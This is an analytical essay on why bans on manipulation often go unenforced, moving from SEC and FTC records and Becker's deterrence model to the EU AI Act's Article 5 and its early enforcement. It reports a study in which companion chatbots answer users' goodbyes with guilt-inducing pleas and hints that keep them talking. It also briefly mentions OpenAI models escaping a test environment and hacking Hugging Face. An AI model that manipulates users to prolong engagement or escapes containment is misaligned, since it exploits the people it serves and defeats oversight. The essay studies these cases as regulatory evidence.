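A company that corrects its accounts publicly reveals a problem. A subscription seller that adds a fourth screen to its cancellation process makes no such disclosure, so an agency that relies on public triggers would probably overlook the change. Busy offices are probably even less likely to pursue it. *Wearing Out the Watchdog*, another study of SEC records, found that offices with large backlogs opened fewer cases after the usual triggers and were especially reluctant to open those that took more resources to investigate, including cases about larger or unfamiliar companies. Consumer agencies may behave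 differently, but a dispute about whether a design distorted people's judgement is also likely to be unfamiliar and take many resources to investigate.

State consumer agencies enforce broadly similar laws in different ways. Cox and colleagues examined all 798 unfair and deceptive practice cases that federal and state authorities resolved in 2014, and sorted state enforcers into seven strategies, from "non-enforcers" to "heavies". They did not try to explain the differences, and a single year of data can make a small office look idle when it is between cases.

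Data protection authorities in the EU vary even more, though all apply the GDPR. The privacy campaign group noyb, in *Data Protection Day* (2025), calculated from official figures that on average 1.3 percent of their cases ended in a fine. Decision Marketing's *Revealed* gives a range for 2018 to 2023 of 0.03 percent in the Netherlands to 6.84 percent in Slovakia. France's share was only 0.10 percent, but its authority imposed the €210 million in cookie fines under separate rules. The percentages are therefore a poor measure of how tough each authority is, but better evidence that a law's text leaves much to the people who apply it.

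### What a large maximum fine achieves

If officials find few breaches, legislators may hope to compensate with heavier penalties. The economist Gary Becker worked out when this should succeed in *Crime and Punishment*, first published in 1968 (Becker 1974). He reasoned that people weigh the probability of punishment (*p*) and its size (*f*), and break a rule when they expect to gain more from doing so than from any other use of their time and money.

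Offenders who are indifferent to risk respond only to the chance of a fine multiplied by its size, so a 1 percent chance of a $10 million fine should deter them as well as a 10 percent chance of a $1 million fine. Because investigators cost money and fines cost society almost nothing, the cheapest way to deter such offenders would be to catch very few and punish them severely.

Becker knew that offenders did not seem to behave this way. Judges of his time believed offenders cared more about the likelihood of punishment than about its severity, which in his model means they like taking risks. He also suggested that judges and juries may refuse to convict when the penalty is very harsh.

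The numbers in the following example are invented. Suppose the fitness app makes $7.5 million from customers who could not find their way out, and its annual turnover is $500 million. The law allows fines of up to 6 percent of turnover, or $30 million. There is a 10 percent chance that an authority notices the design, a 40 percent chance that it then opens a case, and a 50 percent chance that it proves the breach:

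- The chance of a fine is 0.10 × 0.40 × 0.50 = 0.02, or 2 percent.
- Even if the authority always imposes the maximum, the expected fine is 0.02 × $30 million = $600,000.
- The company can expect to come out $6.9 million ahead.

Doubling the maximum would raise the expected fine to only $1.2 million. To cancel the gain at these odds, the fine would have to be $375 million, three-quarters of the company's turnover.

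Suppose the maximum fine stays at $30 million, but the authority regularly inspects subscription sites and notices 60 percent of bad designs. Suppose also that the law limits the number of clicks, so proof is certain. The chance of a fine becomes 0.60 × 0.40 × 1 = 24 percent, and the expected fine is $7.2 million, almost as much as the company gained.

The example leaves out refunds, legal costs and bad publicity, which also help deter companies. But it assumes that authorities impose the maximum fine, which makes the law look like a stronger deterrent. According to the law firm CMS, GDPR fines averaged about €2.28 million between 2018 and 2026, and a few very large ones, such as Meta's €1.2 billion fine, raise that average.

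Weak remedies explain some of the records well. Network Ten had to do little more than circulate the findings and stop the practice, and Temu's main commitments included no payment for its past conduct. But the Commission can fine a platform up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover under the DSA, yet it has issued only one fine under Article 25. The FTC got $245 million from Epic even though it had no quick way to win refunds in court. Weak remedies better explain why companies keep using manipulative designs than why authorities bring few cases.

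### Political backlash and symbolic laws

Congress punished the FTC for trying to restrict children's advertising, and the agency was cautious for years afterwards. Manipulation was only one cause of the dispute. *Achieving Change at the Federal Trade Commission* (2024), published by the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, recalls that the FTC was also accusing breakfast cereal makers of sharing a monopoly. That accusation gave the cereal makers a second reason to want a weaker agency.

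A more recent retreat was at the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which Congress created in 2010 with power over unfair, deceptive or abusive financial practices. The bureau's *2025 Enforcement lookback* reports that it closed about 40 percent of its pending investigations to match new priorities, and dropped 19 public cases. The new priorities favour fraud with identifiable victims and measurable losses over cases based on a perception that consumers made "wrong" choices. Many of the closed investigations concerned subjects other than manipulation, such as lending discrimination, but that preference would make most manipulation cases hard to open.

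Politics can also affect which companies an agency pursues. *Government Preferences and SEC Enforcement* (Heese, 2014) found that companies with many employees for their size were less likely to face SEC enforcement, and attributed this to political pressure to protect jobs.

Politics explains when enforcement drops better than it explains why some bans stay unenforced permanently. According to Gailey and Simms (2026), in *What CFPB enforcement history reveals about future priorities*, the bureau's enforcement tends to be lowest when a new presidential administration begins. The FTC's power over unfair practices returned under almost the same legal test, and the Amazon case survived a change of president. Other enforcers may also step in. Wolverton (2025), in *What goes down comes back up*, reports that private class actions rose as federal enforcement fell, and Hudson Cook's *Bipartisan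 Enforcement Is Rising In Consumer Finance* notes that the association of Democratic state attorneys general hired the CFPB's former director, Rohit Chopra, to help plan their cases.

The political scientist Murray Edelman suggested why some laws may go unenforced from the start. In *Symbols and Political Quiescence* (1960), he distinguished people's interest in resources, such as money or freedom to act, from their interest in symbols that reassure them a threat is under control. A worried public may stop following the issue once a law has passed, whatever officials then do with it. Organised businesses keep following it because they have resources at stake.

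The subliminal policy fits Edelman's account closely. Newspapers reported a scare, the FCC issued a stern notice, and then the FCC and the FTC referred enquiries to each other. ROSCA was also a response to a scandal, but Congress attached penalties to it.

Edelman's theory is hard to test, because anyone can call a dormant law symbolic after the fact. The FTC obtained only three ROSCA penalties in nearly fifteen years, so before the Amazon case a critic might reasonably have called ROSCA symbolic. A fairer test is whether legislators provided inspectors, penalties and money when they passed the law.

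### Other laws, obedience and useless techniques

A ban sometimes has no cases because authorities deal with the conduct by other legal means. Authorities used cookie rules against Google's banner, and a settlement between tobacco companies and the states banned cartoon characters from tobacco advertising while the FTC's case over Joe Camel was still undecided. The DSA requires this substitution, because Article 25 excludes conduct that consumer and privacy law already cover. Substitution cannot explain the enforcement record on subliminal messages, since no other law has produced a series of cases about them.

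The enforcement records offer less support for the explanation that bans go unenforced because they deter violations. Cookie banners with only an accept button disappeared after large fines, but websites adopted newer dark patterns. Three-quarters of the subscription traders that officials checked in 2024 used at least one dark pattern, so fear of the law was not keeping the practice rare.

The most convincing explanation for why bans on subliminal advertising go unenforced is that the technique hardly works. Bustin, Jones and colleagues (2015), in *Who does Red Bull give wings to?*, cite a statistical review of earlier studies that found an average correlation of about 0.06 between subliminal messages and people's choices, which accounts for less than half a percent of the variation in those choices.

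Their own experiment found a larger effect. They showed 140 Americans either "Red Bull" or a scrambled version of the name for 33 milliseconds, then asked how likely they would be to order the drink if they had to stay up late. On a scale from 1 to 7, the group that saw the real name averaged 3.41 and the other group 2.57. The effect did not appear in people with little taste for new and risky experiences.

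This is weak evidence that subliminal advertising would sell anything. Participants reported an intention moments after the flash rather than buying a drink. They also used their own computers, so the researchers could not control exactly how long the words stayed on screen.

But the study suggests that a message matched to someone's personality could have a stronger effect. If advertisers learned to do this reliably, the lack of enforcement might start causing harm.

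The other records cannot be explained by the techniques being ineffective. In Luguri and Strahilevitz's experiment, aggressive dark patterns nearly quadrupled the share of people who kept an unwanted plan, yet many dark patterns are still legal in the United States unless they break a rule about something else.

### How much the comparison can support

The table has only ten rows. If each of the five features before the result were a simple yes or no, there would be 32 possible combinations, so most have no example. Several entries are also matters of judgement, especially those on political cover.

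These rules are also unusual, because people write about laws that produce huge settlements or a surprising lack of enforcement. Typical consumer rules that yield a few modest cases each year get less attention, and a sample with many of them might show a weaker contrast.

The features also tend to occur together. ROSCA cases involve visible screens, a charge on a card, a rule about consent, penalties, and victims almost everyone sympathises with. These records can't show how well ROSCA would have been enforced if one of those features were missing. The effect of money is particularly hard to separate from that of proof, because an unwanted charge gives someone a reason to complain and is also evidence of harm.

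Given those limits, the burden of proof is the best-supported explanation, because it differs between gifts and wills within one legal system and also fits the consent cases. It cannot explain why nobody tries to enforce some rules, so officials' choices and limited time must also play a part. The SEC studies make that very plausible, but they concern a different kind of wrongdoing. Substitute laws clearly explain much of the enforcement gap under Article 25 of the DSA, and subliminal advertising's ineffectiveness probably explains most of the gap there, but neither explanation applies to every rule.

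Vague wording and political backlash matter in particular circumstances. It would be unwise to assume that an unenforced ban has worked unless someone has inspected the conduct it prohibits.

### When low enforcement may be right

Some critics think broad bans on manipulation should rarely be used, which would mean that low enforcement is not necessarily a failure. *Consumer Rights and Algorithms* (2026) argues that the DSA's vague references to manipulation and impaired choice cast doubt on transactions that people have long regarded as voluntary. Almost any shopper might have chosen differently on a less persuasive page, so an official enforcing a broad ban could challenge a cheerful advertisement, a charity's photograph of a hungry child or a well-placed discount.

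Becker's model supports restraint too. Enforcement costs money, so society usually does best to tolerate some violations. Enforcement mistakes also do harm, as Braibanti's imprisonment showed.

In the United States, companies can also object on constitutional grounds, because persuasion is usually speech. In the California case, the trial judge thought NetChoice's free speech challenge to the dark pattern restriction was likely to fail, and blocked the restriction for vagueness instead. The appeals court agreed about vagueness but lifted the order blocking the entire law, because NetChoice had not shown how the law would affect the full range of businesses it covered. EPIC's *Ninth Circuit Deals Another Blow to Big Tech's Campaign for Broad Immunity* (2026) calls the decision a rebuke to sweeping free speech challenges. That description is fair but incomplete, because NetChoice still kept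 the ban on dark patterns from taking effect.

Some scholars think certain forms of manipulation are not speech at all. Schiller's *First Amendment Dialogue and Subliminal Messages* argued, before the judge in the Judas Priest case did, that free speech protects dialogue, which a hidden message does not allow. The argument is persuasive for a ban on hidden frames but much weaker for a ban on the fitness app's six screens, since the customer can read every word and disagree.

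The critics' argument supports writing precise rules, but it is only a weak argument for leaving vague ones unused. A new official may start enforcing a broad ban that has gone unused, so honest sellers still face the uncertainty that worries the critics. Meanwhile, sellers who ignore the ban take customers from those who obey it. A precise rule, such as one requiring that cancelling take no more steps than joining, leaves a company free to advertise, joke, flatter and plead with its customers, and it is hard to see what anyone would lose if authorities enforced it every time.

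## What must a regulator prove under Article 5 of the EU AI Act?

The EU adopted the AI Act in 2024, and Article 5 lists the uses of AI that it bans. The first two concern manipulation. Article 5(1)(a) covers systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques, and Article 5(1)(b) covers systems that exploit people's age, disability or social or economic situation.

Under both bans, a regulator must prove an effect on people's behaviour and significant harm, and Article 5(1)(a) also requires a particular kind of technique. Intent matters much less, but the regulator still has far more to prove than the French privacy authority did when it counted the clicks Google's cookie banner required.

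### What the text requires

The table follows the wording on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a website that reproduces the Act.

| Element | Article 5(1)(a), manipulation | Article 5(1)(b), vulnerability | Is intent needed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI system | Someone puts the system on the EU market, puts it into service or uses it | The same | No |
| Means | A subliminal technique, or a purposefully manipulative or deceptive one | Exploiting a vulnerability due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation | Arguable, because of "purposefully" |
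| Distortion | The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour, by appreciably impairing the ability to make an informed decision | The objective or effect of materially distorting behaviour | No, an effect is enough |
| Decision | One the person would not otherwise have taken | Not mentioned | No |
| Harm | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person, another person or a group | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely, to that person or another person | No |

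A system breaks the law only if it meets every condition in its column. In its February 2025 *EU Commission guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the European Commission counts four conditions for each ban, treating the distortion and the decision as one. It also expects a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The Future of Privacy Forum, a privacy think tank, counts that link as a fifth condition in its series of posts *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*.

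Article 5(1)(b) looks easier to enforce, since the regulator does not have to identify a technique or show that anyone's ability to make an informed decision was impaired. The Commission's reason is that children and other vulnerable people already have less capacity to make such decisions. The summary in *Prohibited practices*, published by Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, lists a subliminal, manipulative or deceptive technique as a condition of both bans. This is apparently a copying mistake, but an official who followed it would try to prove something the law does not require.

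Regulators do not have to prove that the company behind a system intended significant harm, as long as the harm results from the manipulative practice, according to *Recital 29*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

The word "purposefully" is harder to reconcile with this. In its guidelines, the Commission reads it as covering techniques that "objectively aim" to steer people in ways that undermine their free choice, even if no human planned them. A chatbot could learn such techniques from manipulative text in its training data, or because people rated its manipulative answers highly during training. But the guidelines do not bind the courts, and a company could argue that a technique is purposeful only if somebody intended it.

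### How the Commission reads each element

The Commission thinks authorities should interpret the bans narrowly, partly because they carry the Act's highest fines. In the same guidelines, it also recommends a comprehensive approach to harm that includes indirect effects, in keeping with the Act's aim of a high level of protection, so both sides in a dispute will be able to quote the guidelines.

A regulator should be able to prove easily that a chatbot is an AI system. The bans cover both general-purpose and specialised systems, whether free or paid. They probably do not cover the fitness app's cancellation path, because a fixed sequence of screens written by a designer is not an AI system. That could change if the company used AI to choose which screen would hold each customer longest.

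The Act does not define a subliminal technique. The Commission's examples include familiar ones, such as images that flash by too quickly to notice and words masked by other sounds, but also drawing attention away from something and altering a person's sense of time. The last two go beyond the usual meaning of the term, since a distracted person may consciously perceive everything she is shown.

Using one of these techniques is illegal under Article 5 only if the other elements are also present. If an AI system had hidden "Get it" in the Husker-Du advertisement, a regulator would still have to prove that the words materially distorted behaviour and were likely to cause significant harm. The FCC's 1974 policy required proof of neither. Subliminal messages seem to have weak effects, so a successful case about a hidden frame is hard to imagine.

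The Commission's two main examples of manipulative techniques are background sounds or images that make users anxious enough to change what they do, and highly persuasive messages tailored to someone's personal data or weaknesses. Its examples of deception include a chatbot that imitates a relative's voice to carry out a scam. Ordinary factual errors by a chatbot generally do not count, provided the company has warned users about them, built in safeguards and kept the system out of sensitive areas such as health and elections.

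The Commission draws on the EU's 2005 consumer directive to interpret material distortion. A regulator can rely on a technique's likely effect without proving that it changed anyone's behaviour. The usual benchmark is the average member of the group that the system targets. The test is not statistical, so the regulator need not show that some percentage of people gave in. When a system tailors its messages so closely that the average person is no longer a useful benchmark, the regulator can look at the effect on a particular individual.

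This borrowing helps regulators, but the text only partly supports it. In Article 5(1)(a), the words "reasonably likely" apply only to the harm. The distortion must be the system's objective or its effect, and must cause people to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken. A company could therefore argue that the regulator must prove that distortion occurred, unless it was the system's objective.

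Consumer law doesn't help regulators interpret Article 5's requirement of significant harm, because it has no such threshold. The Commission lists physical, psychological and financial harm, and suggests weighing how severe the harm is, how many people it affects, how vulnerable they are, how long it lasts and whether it can be reversed. Serious injury or encouragement to commit suicide qualifies, but bruises and temporary discomfort normally don't.

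Small losses spread over many people are a difficult case. The FTC could treat Orkin's $7 increase as substantial because so many customers paid it. The European Commission also considers scale relevant, but says the effects on individuals should always be "material and significant". Even if AI had kept the fitness app's customers from cancelling, a regulator might struggle to show that a loss of $75 each was significant.

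Companies also have a defence based on precautions. The Commission asks whether they could reasonably have foreseen the harm and whether they took appropriate steps to prevent it. Its example is a wellness chatbot that pushes some users to exercise without rest or water until one has a heart attack. The company breaks the law even if it did not intend the harm, because the chatbot can distort behaviour in a seriously harmful way and the company took no appropriate steps to prevent it. A regulator therefore doesn't have to prove intent, but in practice it may have to show something close to negligence.

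The Commission's examples for Article 5(1)(b) include an AI toy that rewards children for climbing furniture and handling sharp objects, and a system that advertises predatory loans to people in poor neighbourhoods. Temporary unemployment or heavy debt can count as a specific economic situation, but loneliness cannot because anyone may experience it. Exploiting a lonely person may still break Article 5(1)(a).

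### Where lawful persuasion ends

The Commission distinguishes manipulation from persuasion mainly by openness. Persuasion may appeal to emotion as well as reason, but it gives people accurate information and leaves them able to judge it. Manipulation usually works covertly and often benefits the manipulator at the other person's expense. For example, a shop is persuading customers if it reads their emotions with their knowledge in order to help them, but manipulating them if it secretly detects when they are most likely to accept a higher price.

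Consent can make even a subliminal technique lawful. The Commission accepts a language course that uses one if the learner knows about it and has freely agreed. Psychological treatment can also be lawful if it follows medical law and standards. Advertising is not inherently manipulative, and a company that obeys other laws on transparency and fairness is less likely to be breaking Article 5.

Neither ban covers manipulation without significant harm. The Commission would accept a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking, because the discomfort of quitting is temporary and the benefit lasts. It would also accept fake phishing messages that trick employees in security training.

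The test is easiest to apply at the extremes and harder in mixed cases. An honest salesman may benefit at a customer's expense, and a loyal friend may hide an attempt to cheer someone up. Openness does not rule out a violation, since Recital 29 covers techniques that people notice but cannot resist. A chatbot that openly begs its users to stay could therefore still be covered.

### A chatbot that pleads with users who try to leave

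Companion apps offer conversations with an artificial friend, partner or confidant. Many earn money from subscriptions, purchases or advertising, so they benefit when people stay longer. Suppose a user tells her companion that she is going offline and it replies, "I exist solely for you, remember? Please don't leave, I need you!"

That reply comes from *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025), which first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. In three sets of conversations, between 11.5 and 23.2 percent contained a farewell, and more than half of the longest ones did. A manipulative reply to a farewell would therefore mostly reach the users who are already most engaged.

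The researchers then audited six popular apps. An AI model played the user for four exchanges and then sent a scripted goodbye, and the researchers collected 200 replies from each app. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply was manipulative, and they almost always agreed. The share of manipulative replies was 59 percent for PolyBuzz, 57 percent for Talkie, 31 percent for Replika, 26.5 percent for Character.ai and 13.5 percent for Chai, an average of 37.4 percent across these five apps. Flourish, a wellness app run by a public benefit corporation, produced none.

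To measure the effect, the researchers recruited 1,178 American adults to talk to a chatbot named Jessie for 15 minutes and left out 17 who failed a comprehension question. Everyone then sent a goodbye, and Jessie answered with one of six replies chosen at random. Participants could leave at once by clicking a prominent button, or stay for up to ten more minutes.

| Jessie's reply | Average time before leaving | Average number of further messages |
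|---|---|---|
| A polite goodbye | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| "Please don't leave, I need you!" | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
| Surprise that the user is leaving already | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| A demand for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Grabbing the user's arm, in words | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| A hint that there is one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

A regulator could use these results to work through Article 5(1)(a).

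The app plainly contains an **AI system**. Some apps let users create the characters, so a company might blame the user who wrote a clingy one. But the Act exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes, as the Future of Privacy Forum notes in another post in its series, and the Commission expects companies to guard against foreseeable misuse. The company would therefore be the natural defendant.

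**Technique.** The plea is not subliminal, because the user can read every word. The audit is good evidence that several companies' chatbots regularly produce replies that could count as manipulative, and Flourish's clean record suggests that companies can avoid them. However, the audit's definition was broad. The most common type of reply it covered was a suggestion that the user was leaving too soon, and a court might regard "You're leaving already?" as small talk.

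The audit also cannot explain why the chatbots behave this way. A company might have asked for this behaviour, rewarded long conversations in training, or used a model that had read a lot of romantic fiction. The Commission excludes manipulation that is merely incidental if the company has taken suitable precautions. A claim that the manipulation was incidental would be weak for an app that did this in 59 percent of replies and stronger for one that did it in 13.5 percent. Internal documents like Amazon's would help to establish the cause.

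A regulator could also call the plea deceptive, since software doesn't need its user the way a lonely person does. The company would answer that users know they are talking to software. Many probably do know and still feel guilty about leaving.

**Distortion and decision.** The experiment's evidence is strongest on these points. People were randomly assigned the replies they received, so the replies must have caused most of the difference in how long they stayed. Few seem to have changed their minds about leaving. The researchers read 250 of the conversations that continued after a manipulative reply, and in about three-quarters of them the participants repeated that they wanted to go. Enjoyment did not explain why people stayed. More than half of those who answered the plea were being polite.

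Still, the researchers had told participants when to say goodbye, so their farewells did not show a real wish to leave. The participants were also paid and had met Jessie only that day. Guilt did not explain their behaviour, but it might affect someone who has talked to the same companion every night for a year.

It is also debatable whether the replies "appreciably" impaired anyone's ability to decide. The hint worked best because it made people curious, and every participant who answered it showed curiosity. Television cliffhangers hold viewers in the same way. The plea is closer to manipulation because the only reason it gives the user to stay is a machine's supposed feelings, but it was the least effective of the five.

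The study provides no direct evidence of significant harm. The plea kept people for about 26 seconds longer than a polite goodbye. If the effect were the same every day for a year, a user would lose about two and a half hours, which few people would call significant harm. The researchers did not measure sleep, money, depression or dependence, and an experiment lasting less than half an hour could not have shown much about them.

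The Commission's examples treat a companion app as potentially illegal if its emotional cues make users dependent and could lead to suicidal behaviour. They accept a humanlike companion that makes people more engaged, provided the app does not use other manipulative practices likely to cause serious harm or unhealthy attachment. The same emotional appeal could therefore be lawful or unlawful depending on how it affects users.

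A regulator would need evidence gathered over months. It could track night-time use, spending, sleep and contact with other people in two similar groups of users, one whose AI companions plead with them not to leave and one whose companions simply say goodbye. The company could run this comparison most easily because it already has the usage and spending records.

A regulator must show a causal link between the technique and the harm. The Commission excludes harm caused by outside circumstances the company could not foresee. People who become dependent on a companion app may have been lonely or depressed before they downloaded it. A randomized comparison would largely solve this problem, unlike studies of individual tragedies.

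The case would change if the user were 14. Under Article 5(1)(b), the regulator could rely on her age and would not have to show that the plea impaired an informed decision. The Commission accepts that harm tolerable for adults may be unacceptable for children, and its examples include simulated emotions that foster unhealthy attachment in children. But the participants in the experiment had an average age of 42, so it provides little evidence about teenagers. The Commission also thinks Article 5(1)(a) should take precedence when a technique works regardless of a person's vulnerability. A chatbot that begs everyone to stay might therefore fall under the ban that requires more proof, even when the user is a child.

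Companies have one commercial reason to avoid the crudest tactics. In their last experiment, De Freitas and colleagues found that manipulative farewells made people more likely to feel manipulated, to say they would leave the app and to think the company legally liable. Needy and coercive replies provoked these reactions most strongly. As with aggressive dark patterns, complaints will probably concern chatbots that beg or threaten, although chatbots that hint at a secret keep people in the conversation longer.

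### Is the wording at fault?

Some objections to the bans apply only to the Commission's 2021 draft. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, the draft of Article 5(1)(a) covered only subliminal techniques and only systems intended to distort behaviour. It would not have covered the chatbot's plea, because users can see it. A company could also have avoided the ban by showing that its chatbot had learned to plead without being told to.

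The European Parliament's amendments led to much broader bans. The final text covers manipulative and deceptive techniques, unintended effects, and harm to groups. Negotiators also added financial harm and extended the ban on exploiting vulnerabilities to those arising from people's social or economic situations. Some criticisms of the draft may therefore no longer apply.

#### The meaning of "subliminal"

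The lack of a definition of "subliminal" is still a problem. The Commission includes influences whose workings or effects people do not notice, and hardly anyone understands how an online shop chooses which products to show them. Read literally, the Commission's description could cover most recommendation systems. The Future of Privacy Forum also worries that the Commission includes influence on people's values and opinions, a criterion the Forum considers highly subjective and difficult to apply.

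The objection was more serious in 2021, when Article 5(1)(a) covered only subliminal techniques. Now a regulator that cannot prove a message was hidden can argue instead that it was manipulative or deceptive. The vague wording may still worry honest companies, but the other elements of the ban protect most of them.

#### The harm threshold

A stronger criticism of the final text is that its threshold for harm is too high. The Future of Privacy Forum concludes that the conditions are hard to meet and include some very subjective elements. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025) likewise describes Article 5's restrictive scope as limited.

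The Commission's main reply is that other laws deal with less serious harm. Consumer law forbids unfair commercial practices whether or not they involve AI, and the Digital Services Act bans dark patterns on online platforms without requiring proof of harm. This reply is reasonable for companion apps that sell subscriptions, because a consumer authority could challenge the plea without showing that anyone became ill.

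The reply is less convincing outside commerce. The Commission points out that Article 5 protects people in many settings that consumer law does not reach. Suppose a political group offers a free chatbot that makes users feel guilty until they cut off friends who disagree with them. Consumer law would probably not apply, and a regulator might not be able to prove that losing a few friends is significant harm. The high threshold would then leave a gap in protection.

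If any harm were enough to violate Article 5, regulators could threaten very large fines over a cheerful advertisement or a slightly clingy game character. Legislators could have reduced that risk by setting smaller fines for less serious harm, but they chose a single threshold.

#### Harm that builds up slowly

Dependence on a chatbot usually develops over many conversations, none of which does much damage alone. A rule applied to each conversation separately would miss it. The final text partly addresses this, since Recital 29 (as reproduced by Mishcon de Reya) includes harms "that may be accumulated over time". The Commission adds that psychological harm may not be apparent at first, and that regulators need not wait for addiction-like behaviour if it is reasonably likely to develop.

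Recitals guide the interpretation of a law but do not create obligations by themselves, so a company could still dispute how far this extends. Evidence is the greater difficulty, because a regulator that wants to act early must predict harm from months of use, and the best experiment on farewells measured only minutes of use. Waiting until people have been harmed would lose much of the benefit of a preventive ban.

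#### Harm without a changed decision

Some seriously harmful uses of AI fall outside both bans because they do not manipulate the victim. The European Commission reviewed the list of prohibited practices in its *Report Adopted Pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) and concluded that neither Article 5(1)(a) nor Article 5(1)(b) applies to apps that make fake nude images of real people, since the apps do not manipulate the people in the pictures into harmful behaviour.

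Legislators added a separate ban to deal with this gap. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory (2026), from 2 December 2026 it is illegal to offer or use an AI system that makes realistic intimate images of an identifiable person without that person's consent. A regulator can check what the system produces and whether the person agreed, without having to work out whether somebody might have made a different decision.

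In the same review, the Commission was more cautious about companion apps. It thought that Article 5 might already cover those that manipulate people or exploit their vulnerabilities in harmful ways, and decided to monitor the rest and collect more evidence. Legislators could instead have written a narrow rule, such as requiring companion chatbots to accept a user's goodbye without trying to change her mind. An official could check compliance in an afternoon using a test account.

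## Has Article 5 been enforced, and what do the older records predict?

By early December 2026, no authority appeared to have announced a decision under either of Article 5's bans on manipulation. The bans have applied since 2 February 2025, but authorities gained their full enforcement powers only on 2 August 2026, and four months is too short a time to judge whether the bans will go unenforced.

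### Why sources give different dates

The Future of Privacy Forum wrote in early 2026 that the bans had been enforceable since 2 August 2025. But the European Commission wrote in its May 2026 review of the bans that the rules on enforcing them would apply only from 2 August 2026. The dates differ because the Act's chapters began to apply at different times.

| Date | What started or will start to apply |
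|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Chapter II, which contains Article 5 |
| 2 August 2025 | Chapter VII, under which member states name their authorities, and Chapter XII, which sets fines |
| 2 August 2026 | Chapter IX, which covers complaints, investigations and other enforcement, and transparency rules for chatbots and deepfakes |
| 2 December 2026 | New bans on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child sexual abuse material |
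| 2 December 2027 | The main rules for most high-risk AI systems |

From August 2025 the Act had fines and, in some countries, an authority to impose them, which is probably why the Forum called the bans enforceable. But the chapter on how authorities investigate took effect a year later. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) confirms that the AI Office and national authorities began enforcing the Act on 2 August 2026, so that is the better date for judging the record.

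The bans could be enforced in limited ways before then. The Commission pointed out in its February 2025 guidelines that people affected by a prohibited practice could ask a national court directly for an injunction. A member state could also give its own authority powers in national law.

The high-risk rules were also originally due in August 2026. According to the law firm Wilson Sonsini, a package of amendments called the AI Omnibus postponed them but kept the August date for enforcing the bans. For their first eighteen months, the manipulation bans were much like the American broadcasters' codes of 1958, which prohibited subliminal advertising but included no way to enforce this.

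### Who is responsible

Three kinds of authority now share enforcement. The Commission's AI Office supervises AI systems whose provider also made the underlying general-purpose model, and systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines. The European Data Protection Supervisor covers the EU's own institutions, and national authorities cover the rest.

Two companies whose companion apps use identical pleas to keep users from leaving can answer to different regulators. A company that builds its app on its own general-purpose model answers to the AI Office, while one that licenses someone else's model normally answers to a national authority. ChatGPT falls to the AI Office because OpenAI makes the model. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112*, also notes that the Commission has designated ChatGPT a very large search engine under the Digital Services Act.

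Member states had to name their authorities by 2 August 2025, and most missed the deadline. Sources disagree about how far they have caught up, partly because they count different things:

- In March 2026 the Commission's list of national contact points covered eight of the 27 states, according to the European Parliament's Members' Research Service (2026).
- On 17 June 2026 artificialintelligenceact.eu counted nine states that had named both of the required types of authority, 12 that had gone part of the way and six that had named none.
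- By September 2026, Cabas Arráiz (2026), in *Who Will Enforce the EU AI Act?*, had identified 72 bodies in the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Of these, 41 were market surveillance authorities, the type that enforces Article 5.
- CMS's *There are around 2,000 AI market surveillance authorities in the EU* reports that every state had complied. Its much larger total probably includes the many inspectors who already check products such as toys and machinery.

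Cabas Arráiz found some authorities in national laws before they appeared on the Commission's lists, so those lists understate progress. Nearly every state has probably now named an authority on paper, in many cases a year late. Bulgaria's arrangements were still undefined in September. A state that names no authority risks a formal infringement procedure, according to the European Commission's *Market surveillance authorities under AI Act*.

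About two-thirds of the countries that Cabas Arráiz mapped divide the work among existing regulators. The Future of Privacy Forum describes an Irish bill of February 2026 that would make the central bank responsible for prohibited practices in the financial services it regulates, and a workplace commission responsible for those in employment. The media regulator and the data protection authority would each take "certain" others. A mother worried about her son's AI companion might not know which of the four to complain to. Even with only two agencies involved, American officials once referred questions about subliminal advertising back and forth.

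Specialised regulators know their industries, and a bank supervisor will understand a predatory loan better than a general AI agency would. The division causes most trouble for conduct that belongs to no industry, such as emotional pressure from a chatbot.

The AI Office is also small. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff just before the August start (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). Uuk's October newsletter cites a *New York Times* report that about 40 people worked in the Office's AI safety unit. These staff also have to watch for cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control, so probably far fewer work on manipulation. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission President Ursula von der Leyen's party, complained that enforcement of the Act was "not on the level" he wanted.

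### What authorities have done so far

The AI Office's most visible work has concerned dangers other than manipulation. *EU AI Act Enforcement Targets 30 AI Companies* (Mills, 2026) reports that on 1 September 2026 the Commission asked more than 30 AI companies for information about safety, security and copyright. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that the Commission later questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. In the best known, in July, OpenAI models escaped a restricted test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, how they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed. Its questions concerned the duties of companies that make general-purpose models, not Article 5's bans on manipulation.

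Denmark has gone furthest on Article 5. In May 2025 it became the first member state to pass a law implementing the Act, according to PPC Land's *Denmark sets precedent with early AI Act implementation legislation*. The Danish guide to the bans, *Hovedvejledning om de forbudte former for AI-praksis efter AI-forordningens artikel 5*, lists the authority responsible for enforcing each one. Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, the Danish agency for digital government, which published the guide, is responsible for the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people.

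The agency announced in September 2026 that it had finished its first inspections for prohibited AI practices (Digitaliseringsstyrelsen, *Første tilsyn med forbudt AI-praksis er afsluttet*, 2026). It inspected telemarketing, among other industries, but not necessarily for manipulation. The agency also enforces the ban on reading employees' emotions at work, and call centres are an obvious place to look for software that does this. Still, it looked for breaches without waiting for a scandal, which the FCC never did with subliminal messages.

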